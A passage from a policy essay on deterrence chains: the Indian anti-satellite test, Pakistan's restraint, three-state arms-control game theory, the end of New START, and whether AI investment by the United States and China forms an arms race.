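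V.K. Saraswat, then head of the DRDO, India's weapons developer, went further in 2010, announcing that India would have to develop and test the means to destroy enemy satellites, according to Scholz's *India's Space Policy* (2026). By 2012 he was saying India had all the building blocks. *Still Lost in Space?* reports that the DRDO had the capability by then but the government refused to let it test. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, gave permission. Tellis puts the decision about two years before the test, around 2017.

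| Period | What happened in India | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | The DRDO develops the technology, by its own account | 5 years |
| 2012–2017 | No government approves a test | 5 years |
| 2017–2019 | Preparation, a failed attempt on 12 February 2019, then success | 2 years |

If these dates are right, politics delayed the test for as long as engineering did, but the DRDO may have needed several more years than it admitted. The head of a weapons laboratory has a strong incentive to say that his weapon is ready. The interceptor India was developing reached only 97 kilometres in a February 2017 test, and the first shot at the satellite failed 30 seconds into flight.

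Tellis says that China's demonstration "precipitated entirely" the Indian test, noting that India had good relations with every other space power and no reason to threaten their satellites. Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary, said that the capability "redresses the India-China strategic balance". This explains convincingly why India wanted the weapon, but less convincingly why it tested when it did. In May 2013 China launched a rocket that reportedly reached about 30,000 kilometres, probably to test a weapon against higher satellites, and this may have strengthened the DRDO's case. But a new Indian prime minister's willingness to approve a test seems a more direct cause.

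A response ratio or a yearly count of weapons would describe India's reaction poorly. China and India each destroyed one satellite, 12 years apart, so a researcher who allowed five years for a response would have concluded that India had ignored China. The 2007 test gave Indian officials an argument that they could keep making until a government accepted it. What India was reacting to is also easier to identify here than with warheads, because one year's additions to China's arsenal are hard to separate from the next.

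### A treaty, prestige and an election

India also feared that a treaty might shut it out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and India first tested in 1974. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, who interviewed Indian officials about China's arsenal, said in a 2019 discussion in The Hindu that India's anti-satellite test had been in the making since 2007. She attributed it to concern about what China could do to Indian satellites and a wish to avoid a similar treaty for space that would ban future Indian tests. The Secure World Foundation considers the wish to avoid such a treaty a prime motive.

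India tested successfully once and then stopped, which fits the treaty explanation, because one success would be enough to put it among the states that had tested before a ban. To deter China, India would need a usable stock of weapons suited to the attacks it expected. Tellis accepts that India's interceptor mainly deters attacks that physically destroy satellites, which he thinks are the least likely kind. Since 2007 China has kept its anti-satellite missiles but put more effort into jamming, cyberattacks, lasers and satellites that could grab or push others. India copied a type of weapon that China was coming to rely on less, which suggests that it acted out of imitation as well as fear.

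Modi stressed prestige when he announced the test on television, calling India "a global space power" and the achievement a moment of pride for every Indian. Only the United States, Russia and China had carried out such a test before. The test also served the DRDO's own interests. It checked the infrared sensor and steering system of the agency's missile defence interceptor, and a public success helped the agency's reputation after setbacks on other projects for the armed forces.

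The announcement came during a general election campaign, and opposition parties accused Modi of using the test to win votes. Tellis doubts this motive because the decision was two years old and India had already attempted a test in February. Neither point rules it out, since the government knew in 2017 that an election was due in spring 2019, and both attempts came shortly before it. The election could explain the date and the television address, but not the decade of work before them.

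Since its 2019 test, India has not tested at higher altitudes or deployed interceptors for use against Chinese satellites, steps that together would make deterrence look like the main motive. Nor has it pressed for a ban, a step that would strengthen the treaty explanation.

### The moratorium and India's plans since

On 18 April 2022, five months after Russia's test, the United States promised to conduct no more destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) notes that it was the first spacefaring nation to do so. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out at the time that the United States could still develop such weapons or test them without hitting anything. FAS argues that Washington would have been unlikely to make the promise if it had doubted that its existing weapons worked. By 2025, 37 other countries had made the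 same commitment, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed a resolution against destructive anti-satellite tests by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, while India and Pakistan abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. India's abstention is some evidence against the explanation that it tested in 2019 to prove it had the weapon before a treaty banned testing, since by 2022 it no longer had that reason to resist a ban. But India often withholds support from rules that it did not help to write, and it had opposed a European code of conduct for space for that reason.

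China and Russia want a treaty against placing weapons in space instead. At its 2025 session, the General Assembly voted 177 to 2 for a general resolution on preventing an arms race in space, with the United States and Israel opposed (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). A resolution against being the first to put weapons in space passed more narrowly, by 123 to 52. The assembly's disarmament committee approved that resolution again in October 2026, according to Cao's Xinhua report *外交部：愿推动外空探索成果惠及全人类* (2026).

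These votes have not stopped the competition. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report examines reports that China may have a new anti-satellite interceptor. *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (Arete News, December 2026) reported that senior American defence officials had acknowledged a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

India has since moved towards other ways of fighting in space. It created a Defence Space Agency in 2019 and held its first joint military space exercise four months after the test. The DRDO's head also announced work on energy weapons, electromagnetic pulses and weapons that would operate in orbit. India is among the countries planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect other satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*.

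India's largest current plan is to add 52 defence and surveillance satellites by 2029. According to Scholz, the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan and the 2020 border clash with China led to the demand for better surveillance, and the 2025 conflict with Pakistan led India to speed up the plan. Doubts about the United States as a partner also contributed, so China is only one of several causes.

### Why Pakistan has not followed

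By the FAS rule of thumb, Pakistan's Shaheen-III missile, which has a range of 2,750 kilometres, could lift the same payload to nearly 1,400 kilometres, well above the satellites that China and India destroyed. Pakistan would still need precise tracking and a kill vehicle that could find and hit a satellite. India could adapt an interceptor from its missile defence programme, but Pakistan has no known equivalent. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report covers 13 countries, including Iran and North Korea, but not Pakistan, so there is probably little public sign of a Pakistani anti-satellite programme.

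Cost alone is a weaker explanation. Pakistan found the money to develop Ababeel against Indian missile defences and to create a rocket force after the 2025 conflict. It would probably fund an anti-satellite weapon too if it thought one was worth having.

Indian satellites may not be valuable enough for Pakistan to want to destroy them. India's own surveillance satellites failed to give it timely warning of Chinese movements before the 2020 border clash, and it then signed an agreement for access to American satellite data. Destroying a few Indian satellites would not necessarily leave its army without satellite data. Pakistan could also try to jam their signals, which would be cheaper and leave no debris to endanger Chinese spacecraft.

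Chinese help gives Pakistan another reason to hold back. China launches satellites for Pakistan and supports its space research. In the discussion in The Hindu, the analyst D. Raghunandan noted that many countries use satellites belonging to others, so shooting down a country's own satellites might not cut its military communications. If Pakistan relies on Chinese satellites, India would have to attack China's property to cut Pakistan's communications. Tellis thinks China might secretly interfere with Indian satellites during a war between India and Pakistan. Pakistan would then be arming less because an ally could act against Indian satellites for it, which is the negative reaction that Beckmann and colleagues allow for in their model.

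No Pakistani official appears to have publicly explained why Pakistan has not tested an anti-satellite weapon. The lack of an interceptor would be enough to explain this for now, but Chinese help and the limited value of the targets better explain why Pakistan does not seem to be working on one. If Pakistan bought a suitable interceptor from China and still ran no test for many years, a lack of technology would no longer be a good explanation.

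It is also too early to conclude that the sequence ended with India. India tested twelve years after China, and Pakistan would match that interval if it tested in 2031. India's 52 new satellites would give Pakistan more targets, but destroying one would matter less because India would have so many others.

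## Why two states cannot limit arms they need against a third

India and Pakistan have no agreement that limits their nuclear arsenals. According to Einhorn and Sidhu, this is partly because India does not want limits with Pakistan that would restrict its options against China. If so, the deterrence chain blocks arms control as well as spreading arms.

### Incompatible limits

Suppose, for illustration, that India needs at least 250 warheads against China, but Pakistan will accept India having no more than 200. No limit on India's arsenal can satisfy both governments, even if they trust each other and can count each other's warheads perfectly.

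| Fictitious case | Fewest warheads India needs against China | Most Pakistan will accept | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 250 | 200 | None |
| China cuts its forces | 150 | 200 | 150 to 200 |
| India makes its own warheads harder to destroy | 190 | 200 | 190 to 200 |
| India also limits its army near Pakistan | 250 | 275 | 250 to 275 |

The number of warheads India needs depends mostly on how many would survive a Chinese attack and get through China's defenses, so only some Chinese cuts would reduce it. China could scrap hundreds of missiles meant for the United States without changing India's need for 250 warheads. India could lower that number itself by moving warheads to submarines, but those submarines also alarm Pakistan, which might then accept fewer than 200 Indian warheads.

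India has about 190 warheads, so a limit of 200 would not force it to dismantle any. But India would give up the option of building more later, which could matter a lot if China reaches 1,000.

### Zagare's game with three states

In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) models a rivalry in which three states, each wary of the other two, choose whether to arm or hold back. A state that holds back loses 1 unit but produces 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension, which all three states share equally.

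| States that hold back | Payoff to each state that holds back | Payoff to each state that arms |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | – |
| Two | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| One | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| None | – | 0 |

A state gets 1/3 more by arming, whatever the others do. All three therefore arm and get 0, although each would get 1 if none armed. This is a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

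The effect of a third state is clearest with a smaller benefit, 1.5 units for each state that holds back. Two states on their own would share 3 units if both held back, and each would gain 0.5 after subtracting its cost of 1. If a third state enters the rivalry and keeps arming, it takes a third of the benefits. The other two then get 1 unit each, which only covers their costs, so they gain nothing from their agreement.

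Under Zagare's general rule, an agreement among m of n states leaves its members better off only if m is greater than n/r, where r is the benefit of one state's restraint divided by what that state gives up. When r is 2, an agreement between two of three rival states is enough, but with four rivals at least three must agree.

Even a pair that gains from an agreement has trouble keeping it, because either member would get 2/3 instead of 1/3 by breaking it. Zagare takes a possible solution from Norman Schofield, who showed that the pair could get the third state to join by giving it more than it gets by arming. With r at 2, the three states would have 3 units to divide instead of 2, so the pair could give the third state 5/3 and keep 2/3 each. However, the last state to join then gets the most, so every state has a reason to wait.

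The game fits the India example only loosely. In the game, each state has the same incentive to arm whatever the third state does, so Chinese restraint would not make India more willing to hold back, whereas in the example it makes an Indian limit possible. The game also treats all three states as rivals, but China and Pakistan are not rivals.

Laboratory experiments give Zagare some support. They have generally found less cooperation among three players than between two, but a 1976 experiment found that larger groups cooperated more if the gains from cooperation grew faster than the group's size.

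### Pakistan's strategic restraint regime

After the 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan proposed to India a "strategic restraint regime" that combines nuclear restraint, a balance of conventional forces and the settlement of disputes. The body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons repeated the offer in 2016, according to Dawn's *Nuclear restraint potential* (2016), and Pakistan's ambassador has since told the UN General Assembly that the offer remains open. India has consistently rejected it.

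Pakistan's proposed Strategic Restraint Regime leaves China out. *Pakistan's proposal for Strategic Restraint Regime*, from the Pakistani think tank SVI, presents the exclusion of great powers as an advantage, but for India it is a serious defect. India once suggested a common nuclear doctrine that would include China. According to SSPC's *Subcontinental Woes*, this appeared to dismay Pakistani officials, and China responded cautiously. China also has reason to avoid such talks because, as Kulkarni's 2022 report on an expert workshop explains, it does not accept India and Pakistan as legitimate nuclear states or as equal partners in discussing nuclear weapons.

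India made a similar argument about conventional arms in November 2026, saying that its security concerns extended beyond its region (webindia123's *India, Israel vote against Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolution*, 2026). India and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution from Pakistan and Belarus on regional arms control, which a UN committee approved by 180 votes to 2 (The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026).

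Still, India would probably reject Pakistan's proposal even if China were no threat. A conventional balance would take away India's advantage over Pakistan, and the part about disputes would reopen the question of Kashmir.

Limits on short-range missiles would be a better test of how much China matters. About 40 of India's warheads are for Prithvi-II and Agni-I missiles, which India needs only against Pakistan. India could limit these in return for limits on Pakistan's Nasr missile without weakening itself against China. The two countries have never made such a deal, so China cannot be the only obstacle. Pakistan has its own reason to refuse, since it wants Nasr to stop the Indian army. If India offered this deal while still refusing an overall limit, that would be good evidence that it refuses the overall limit because of China.

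### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty applied to American and Russian missiles everywhere, so the United States could not deploy ground-based medium-range missiles in Asia to counter China's. Zagare thinks China was the main reason the United States withdrew in 2019, and that Russia's violations were the justification. He notes that the Trump administration began seeking an agreement with both Russia and China shortly after announcing that it would leave.

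The official account leaves China out. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that Russian violations had put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that new American missiles of the type the treaty had banned were close to deployment.

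Both reasons probably mattered. The treaty lasted three decades without China, so China's absence did not make a two-state agreement impossible from the start. But once China had a large missile force, the United States had more to gain by leaving. A ban that covered only Europe would have let the United States deploy missiles against China, but it would not have resolved the Russian violations. If the United States now sends most of its new missiles to Asia, Zagare's explanation will look stronger.

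### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

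Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the day before New START expired that real arms control was impossible without China, according to Kimball (2026) in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*. DiNanno likewise called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate" in 2026.

China's new silos give this argument some force. Suppose the United States needs all 1,550 of its deployed warheads against Russia and another 640 to aim two at each of those silos, for a total of 2,190. If the treaty raised both countries' limits to 2,190, Russia could deploy 640 more too, and the United States might then decide it needed still more.

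The argument is much weaker if the United States wants only to retaliate. The warheads that survived an attack could hit either Russia or China, so the United States would not need a separate set for each unless both attacked. How much China hinders a US–Russian limit therefore depends heavily on whether American planners insist on counterforce.

The United States also had reasons unrelated to China for its refusal. DiNanno complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which he put in the thousands, and new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Trump told the *New York Times* in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". A one-year extension would also have done little to weaken the United States against China, since the country would have kept warheads in reserve that it could deploy later.

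Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. A senior American official said he knew of no agreement to do so, according to RFE/RL.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the United States is still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format.

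China has long said that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts before it joins them. Xi's published statement at the summit did not repeat that condition, but it is unclear whether China has dropped it. That morning Trump told Fox News that China was willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He said such a cut would be hard for him to make.

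If Trump described China's terms accurately, Russia is now the third state whose arsenal is an obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China. A cut of 2,000 warheads would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times China's 620. But Russia has about 4,400, and no American president is likely to accept 1,700 unless Russia makes large cuts too.

### Distrust, verification, domestic opposition and unequal arsenals

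Distrust makes an arms limit harder to agree on, because each side wants inspections or a margin of safety, but it does not rule one out. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and still signed several treaties. Distrust alone therefore does not explain the lack of limits, even though Pakistan does not believe India's doctrine and DiNanno accused Russia of ignoring promises it made in the early 1990s to reduce its shorter-range weapons.

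Verification would be a major obstacle for India and Pakistan, which keep their warhead numbers secret, but it explains less about why New START ended. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* points out that Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits but not its verification measures. Washington could have asked for inspections in return but did not. If it now rejected an offer that included full inspections, verification would explain even less.

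Domestic politics can help or hinder arms limits. When considering New START, the US Senate insisted on a later agreement about Russia's shorter-range weapons. In 2026, however, Democrats in both houses of Congress introduced resolutions calling for a new agreement with Russia. Pakistan's army has a more lasting interest in the rivalry with India. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, argues that hostility towards India helps the army keep its dominant role in politics.

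China's refusal to join the talks has more to do with unequal arsenals than with a third state. A foreign ministry spokesman said in February that it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join, because its forces were not on the same level as America's (The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). Equal limits at today's American level would allow China to build thousands more warheads, while limits at each country's current level would make China's inferiority permanent. China would face this choice even if India and Russia had no nuclear weapons.

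The need for arms against a third state helps explain India's objection to an overall limit and part of the American case against renewing New START. It does little to explain why China refuses to take part, or why India and Pakistan have not limited weapons they need only against each other.

### Agreements that lasted

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every 1 January. The agreement has outlasted the 1999 war and several crises.

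The agreement between India and Pakistan works despite China because it restricts what they may attack without limiting their weapons. India can promise to spare a Pakistani reactor without giving up any warheads it might need against China. The agreement needs no inspectors because nobody could hide an attack on a reactor and the fallout could harm both countries.

Two states can also limit their weapons when a third state's arsenal is small enough to ignore. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had 99% of the world's roughly 65,000 warheads. The few hundred held by other states made little difference to how many either needed. New START also began in a favourable period, when China had about 250 warheads.

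### Ratios among several powers

If several states need different numbers of weapons, they can agree on unequal limits. The major naval powers did this at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships, the largest warships, and a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy each received 1.75 on the same scale.

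Japan wanted a ratio of 10:10:7 but accepted a lower one after the United States and Britain let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and scrap an older one instead. They also promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. Zagare thinks this resembles Schofield's solution, in which two states agree first and then offer the third an incentive to join.

The agreement did not cover cruisers, destroyers or submarines. A conference in 1927 failed to limit them because the United States and Britain could not agree on what equality between their fleets meant. They settled this by 1930 and reached a wider agreement with Japan in London. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaties expired two years later. From the start, Japan had accepted a smaller share than it wanted, and an unequal ratio is hard to maintain once a rising power thinks it deserves more.

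No group of nuclear states has tried a ratio, and one would have the same weakness. The Washington figures would also not suit today's arsenals. If the United States kept 3,700 warheads, a 5:5:3 ratio would allow China 2,220, more than three times the 620 it has now. To hold China at 620, the United States and Russia would each have to come down to about 1,030. The terms Trump described would give a US–China ratio of roughly 5:1.8, close to what France and Italy accepted in 1922.

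A freeze would avoid the argument over shares, at least at first. In the Arms Control Association's December editorial, Daryl Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France stop enlarging their nuclear forces while they negotiate. Nobody has agreed to this either. The proposal would leave India and Pakistan free to build more weapons, but a frozen Chinese arsenal would give India less reason to do so.

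### Limits on types and notice of tests

Limits on a type of weapon work best when each side needs that type only against the other. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, but the United States later wanted such missiles to use against China. India and Pakistan could avoid this problem by limiting their shortest-range missiles first. India's aircraft and Agni-II missiles would be harder to limit because they can reach both Pakistan and China.

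Advance notice of missile tests is easier still, because a state that gives notice keeps all its weapons. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The United States and Russia have similar arrangements for missile launches and large strategic exercises. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that these were still in place, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. In October he said that the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings, RIA Novosti reported. Such arrangements can last after limits on weapons have ended, but they reduce only the risk of a misunderstanding and do not stop a buildup.

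### The Brookings proposals

Several of the measures that Einhorn and Sidhu's group recommended would extend a two-state agreement to all four states.

| Proposal | What it builds on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on declared nuclear facilities | India–Pakistan agreement of 1988 | Still only between India and Pakistan |
| Notice of more kinds of missile test | Existing two-state arrangements | No four-state version |
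| A joint promise by seven nuclear states not to test | Each state's own moratorium | Not adopted; the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020 |
| China takes part in practice New START inspections | US–Russian inspections | No longer possible under the expired treaty |
| The United States does not try to cancel China's deterrent, and China does not seek equal numbers | No earlier agreement | Not adopted; Golden Dome and China's buildup make it harder |

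The group also proposed a dialogue among the four states plus Russia, Britain and France. Existing official talks are narrower. The five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have met since 2010, without India or Pakistan, and have not agreed on any reductions. The Shenzhen dialogue also excludes India and Pakistan, and includes only three of the five.

None of the proposals sets a numerical limit on any state's arsenal. Perhaps the participants wanted a list that everyone could accept, but even former officials speaking only for themselves did not agree on a limit. Like the 1988 agreement, most of the measures could be adopted by a state without giving up weapons it wants against a third state.

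The proposed understanding between the United States and China is the exception, because it would restrain both countries' forces. Some participants suggested that India and Pakistan might accept certain kinds of restraint only after the United States and China had shown some. But India would still need as many warheads if the understanding allowed China to build more DF-26s and missile defences.

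## Whether AI investment is aimed at rivals as warheads are

Governments can negotiate over warheads because everyone knows what a warhead is for. The purpose of AI spending is harder to judge, since the same building full of chips can run a chatbot, design drugs or search satellite images for mobile missiles. Four conditions help to show whether a state or company is spending against a rival:

1. The rival's holdings determine how much it spends.
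2. It would spend less if the rival disappeared.
3. The spending makes the rival less secure.
4. The rival can observe the spending.

A state is reacting to a rival if the rival's holdings drive its spending and it would spend less without that rival. The rival has a reason to react in turn if it can see the spending and the spending harms its security. A state in the middle of a chain must both react and provoke a reaction. The state at the start only has to alarm the next one, whatever its own reasons for spending.

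| Spending | Rival determines its size | Would shrink without the rival | Makes the rival less secure | Rival can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| American private data centres | No | A little | Depends on their use | The buildings, but not their use |
| US government AI policy | Loosely | Much of it | Export controls do | Mostly |
| Chinese state AI funding | Loosely | Mainly the chip programmes | Depends on its use | Partly |
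| Military AI | Unclear | Mostly | Yes | Poorly |

Countries build warheads largely, but not entirely, in response to rivals. American planners who want two warheads for each Chinese silo base their needs on China's arsenal, but India's needs depend more on how many of its own weapons would survive an attack. Pakistan would have little use for its arsenal without India, while Xi Jinping might want a larger one for status regardless of what the United States had. Arsenals are also only partly visible to rivals, since satellites can find silos but not the warheads inside them.

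### Private data centres

Most AI spending is private. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, says American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres. They could have built far less if their only aim were to stay ahead of China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest data centre in the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

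Horinger has about the same capacity as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. Since then, the record has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which also published the Horinger study. Sites owned or used by Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record, and each one that lost it was overtaken by another American site.

Some of this spending might still disappear without Chinese competition. Companies cite that competition when they ask for faster construction permits and lighter regulation, and they would probably build more slowly if they didn't get them. But American companies might also win their former Chinese competitors' customers, and then need more data centres.

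Whether an American data centre makes China less secure depends on what its owner runs on it. India's uninspected power reactors raise a similar problem for Pakistan, because they normally make electricity but could make weapons plutonium. Switching a data centre from customer service to military research would be even easier, and the change might not be visible to satellites.

### What companies tell legislators and investors

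AI companies often bring up China when lobbying Washington. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. OpenAI used the rivalry to support every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules for training data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

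Beating China earns investors in a data centre nothing unless customers or governments pay for the result. The rivalry can still attract their money if they expect it to raise demand. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival" depended on the AI contest. He then started a fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund could profit from an American building boom whether or not China was racing.

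Companies also use the rivalry to justify opposite policies. The chipmaker Nvidia has called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wants tighter controls to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them. Their commercial interests explain the disagreement well, though Amodei may also believe what he says and could be right.

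If an American company raised its spending plans after a Chinese advance and told shareholders that the advance was the reason, that would be good evidence that it was reacting to China. The evidence would be stronger if the company then cut those plans when China fell behind.

### American and Chinese government policy

American policy has the clearest language about a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and describes victory as imperative. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Biden administration officials told Axios that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. The export controls the administration introduced in October 2022 were meant to hold China back and would make no sense without a foreign rival.

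Later decisions fit this picture less well. In 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling some chips to China, which angered national security experts (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). It later allowed conditional sales of the more capable H200. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought winning meant that the world runs on American technology. On that view, selling chips to China could count as a success.

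Officials can also cite a rival to justify a decision they have already made. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right. R1 may have helped to defend the decision, but Trump had little time to react to the model before revoking the order.

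China's published AI plans are mostly about its economy. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which implies comparison with other countries. But its main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Published plans can leave out military aims, but China has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. According to Transformer's article, a serious state project to build AGI would require this.

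The money involved is less clear. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, a trade-press report (Hart, 2026), puts planned investment in Chinese computing capacity at $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year. That figure may include company money. Nothing in the 9,800-exaflop target ties it to American capacity.

Chinese spending on domestic chips is different because American controls make it much more urgent, although China would have wanted its own chip industry anyway. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American controls lead China to look for ways to pressure the United States, perhaps over Taiwan. Part of China's reaction might therefore take forms other than AI spending.

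### Military AI budgets

Military AI comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but the published sums are small. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Horinger alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

These requests probably understate AI's contribution to the armed forces, since a new aircraft or satellite may contain a lot of AI that nobody budgets for separately. China's military AI spending is even harder to establish. Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, so legislators had reason to seek an independent estimate.

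### Is "arms race" the right term?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat AI as a contest for strategic advantage. They expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Advanced AI might also find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence far more effective, which would threaten a rival's second-strike capability. They conclude that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage. Fearon, who has modelled arms races, doubts that even superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could overcome every countermeasure.

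Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival that falls behind to sabotage the leader's AI projects through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, missile strikes. If they are right, the rival may not build more data centres in response. A response ratio based on AI investment would then be zero even though the rival had attacked the leader's projects.

China's behaviour so far is hard to reconcile with the view that AI investment is aimed at rivals as warheads are. China has not centralised its compute, despite a large disadvantage at the biggest computing sites. Perhaps Beijing does not yet share the opinion of what AI can do that underlies this view, or it lacks the chips to respond. The view would look much stronger if China took control of its companies' best chips for a single state project.

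*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but he finds that the stronger versions of the story are promoted almost entirely by people in the West, and he notes that many of them benefit from it. People can benefit from a claim that is true, so China's plans and behaviour are better evidence for his argument than the motives of those who promote the story.

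The story of an AI race could become true if enough people act on it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Americans insist on a race. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference said the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. If so, China could react to American words before it has good information about American spending.

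Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" was the wrong term because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and military spending on it was too small. Private investment has boomed since then, but his first point still holds. States also compete over things that are not weapons, however. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic AI race to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country that fears losing its oil supply might well react to a rival's purchases, even if both want the oil mostly for civilian use.

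So "arms race" is a reasonable name for military AI and a misleading one for AI investment as a whole.

### Racing inside one country

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a race to AGI exists, but says it is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States. Companies in such a race can push each other to build more even without a foreign rival. If one builds a larger data centre, a second may expand too for fear of losing customers and researchers, and both end up with more than they had planned.

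Companies' secrecy suggests that they take this competition seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Those developers could include Chinese companies, but Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

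In Richardson's equations, this domestic competition would belong in the grievance term, since American spending would keep rising even if China had no AI. China would still see total American spending rise, so the United States could start a chain reaction without responding to China, and China's response would have little effect on American investment.

Comparing American and Chinese spending may not show whether one country is reacting to the other. Companies in both countries may expand because the same technical advance has made AI more useful, just as a rise in oil prices can raise two military budgets at once. Better evidence would come from an event in only one country, such as a merger that weakened competition between American developers. If Chinese investment then slowed for no other reason, China had probably been reacting to that competition.

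### What to count in place of warheads

The size of the American lead over China depends heavily on what one counts. The first row below comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), the second from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and the last from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

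| Measure | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
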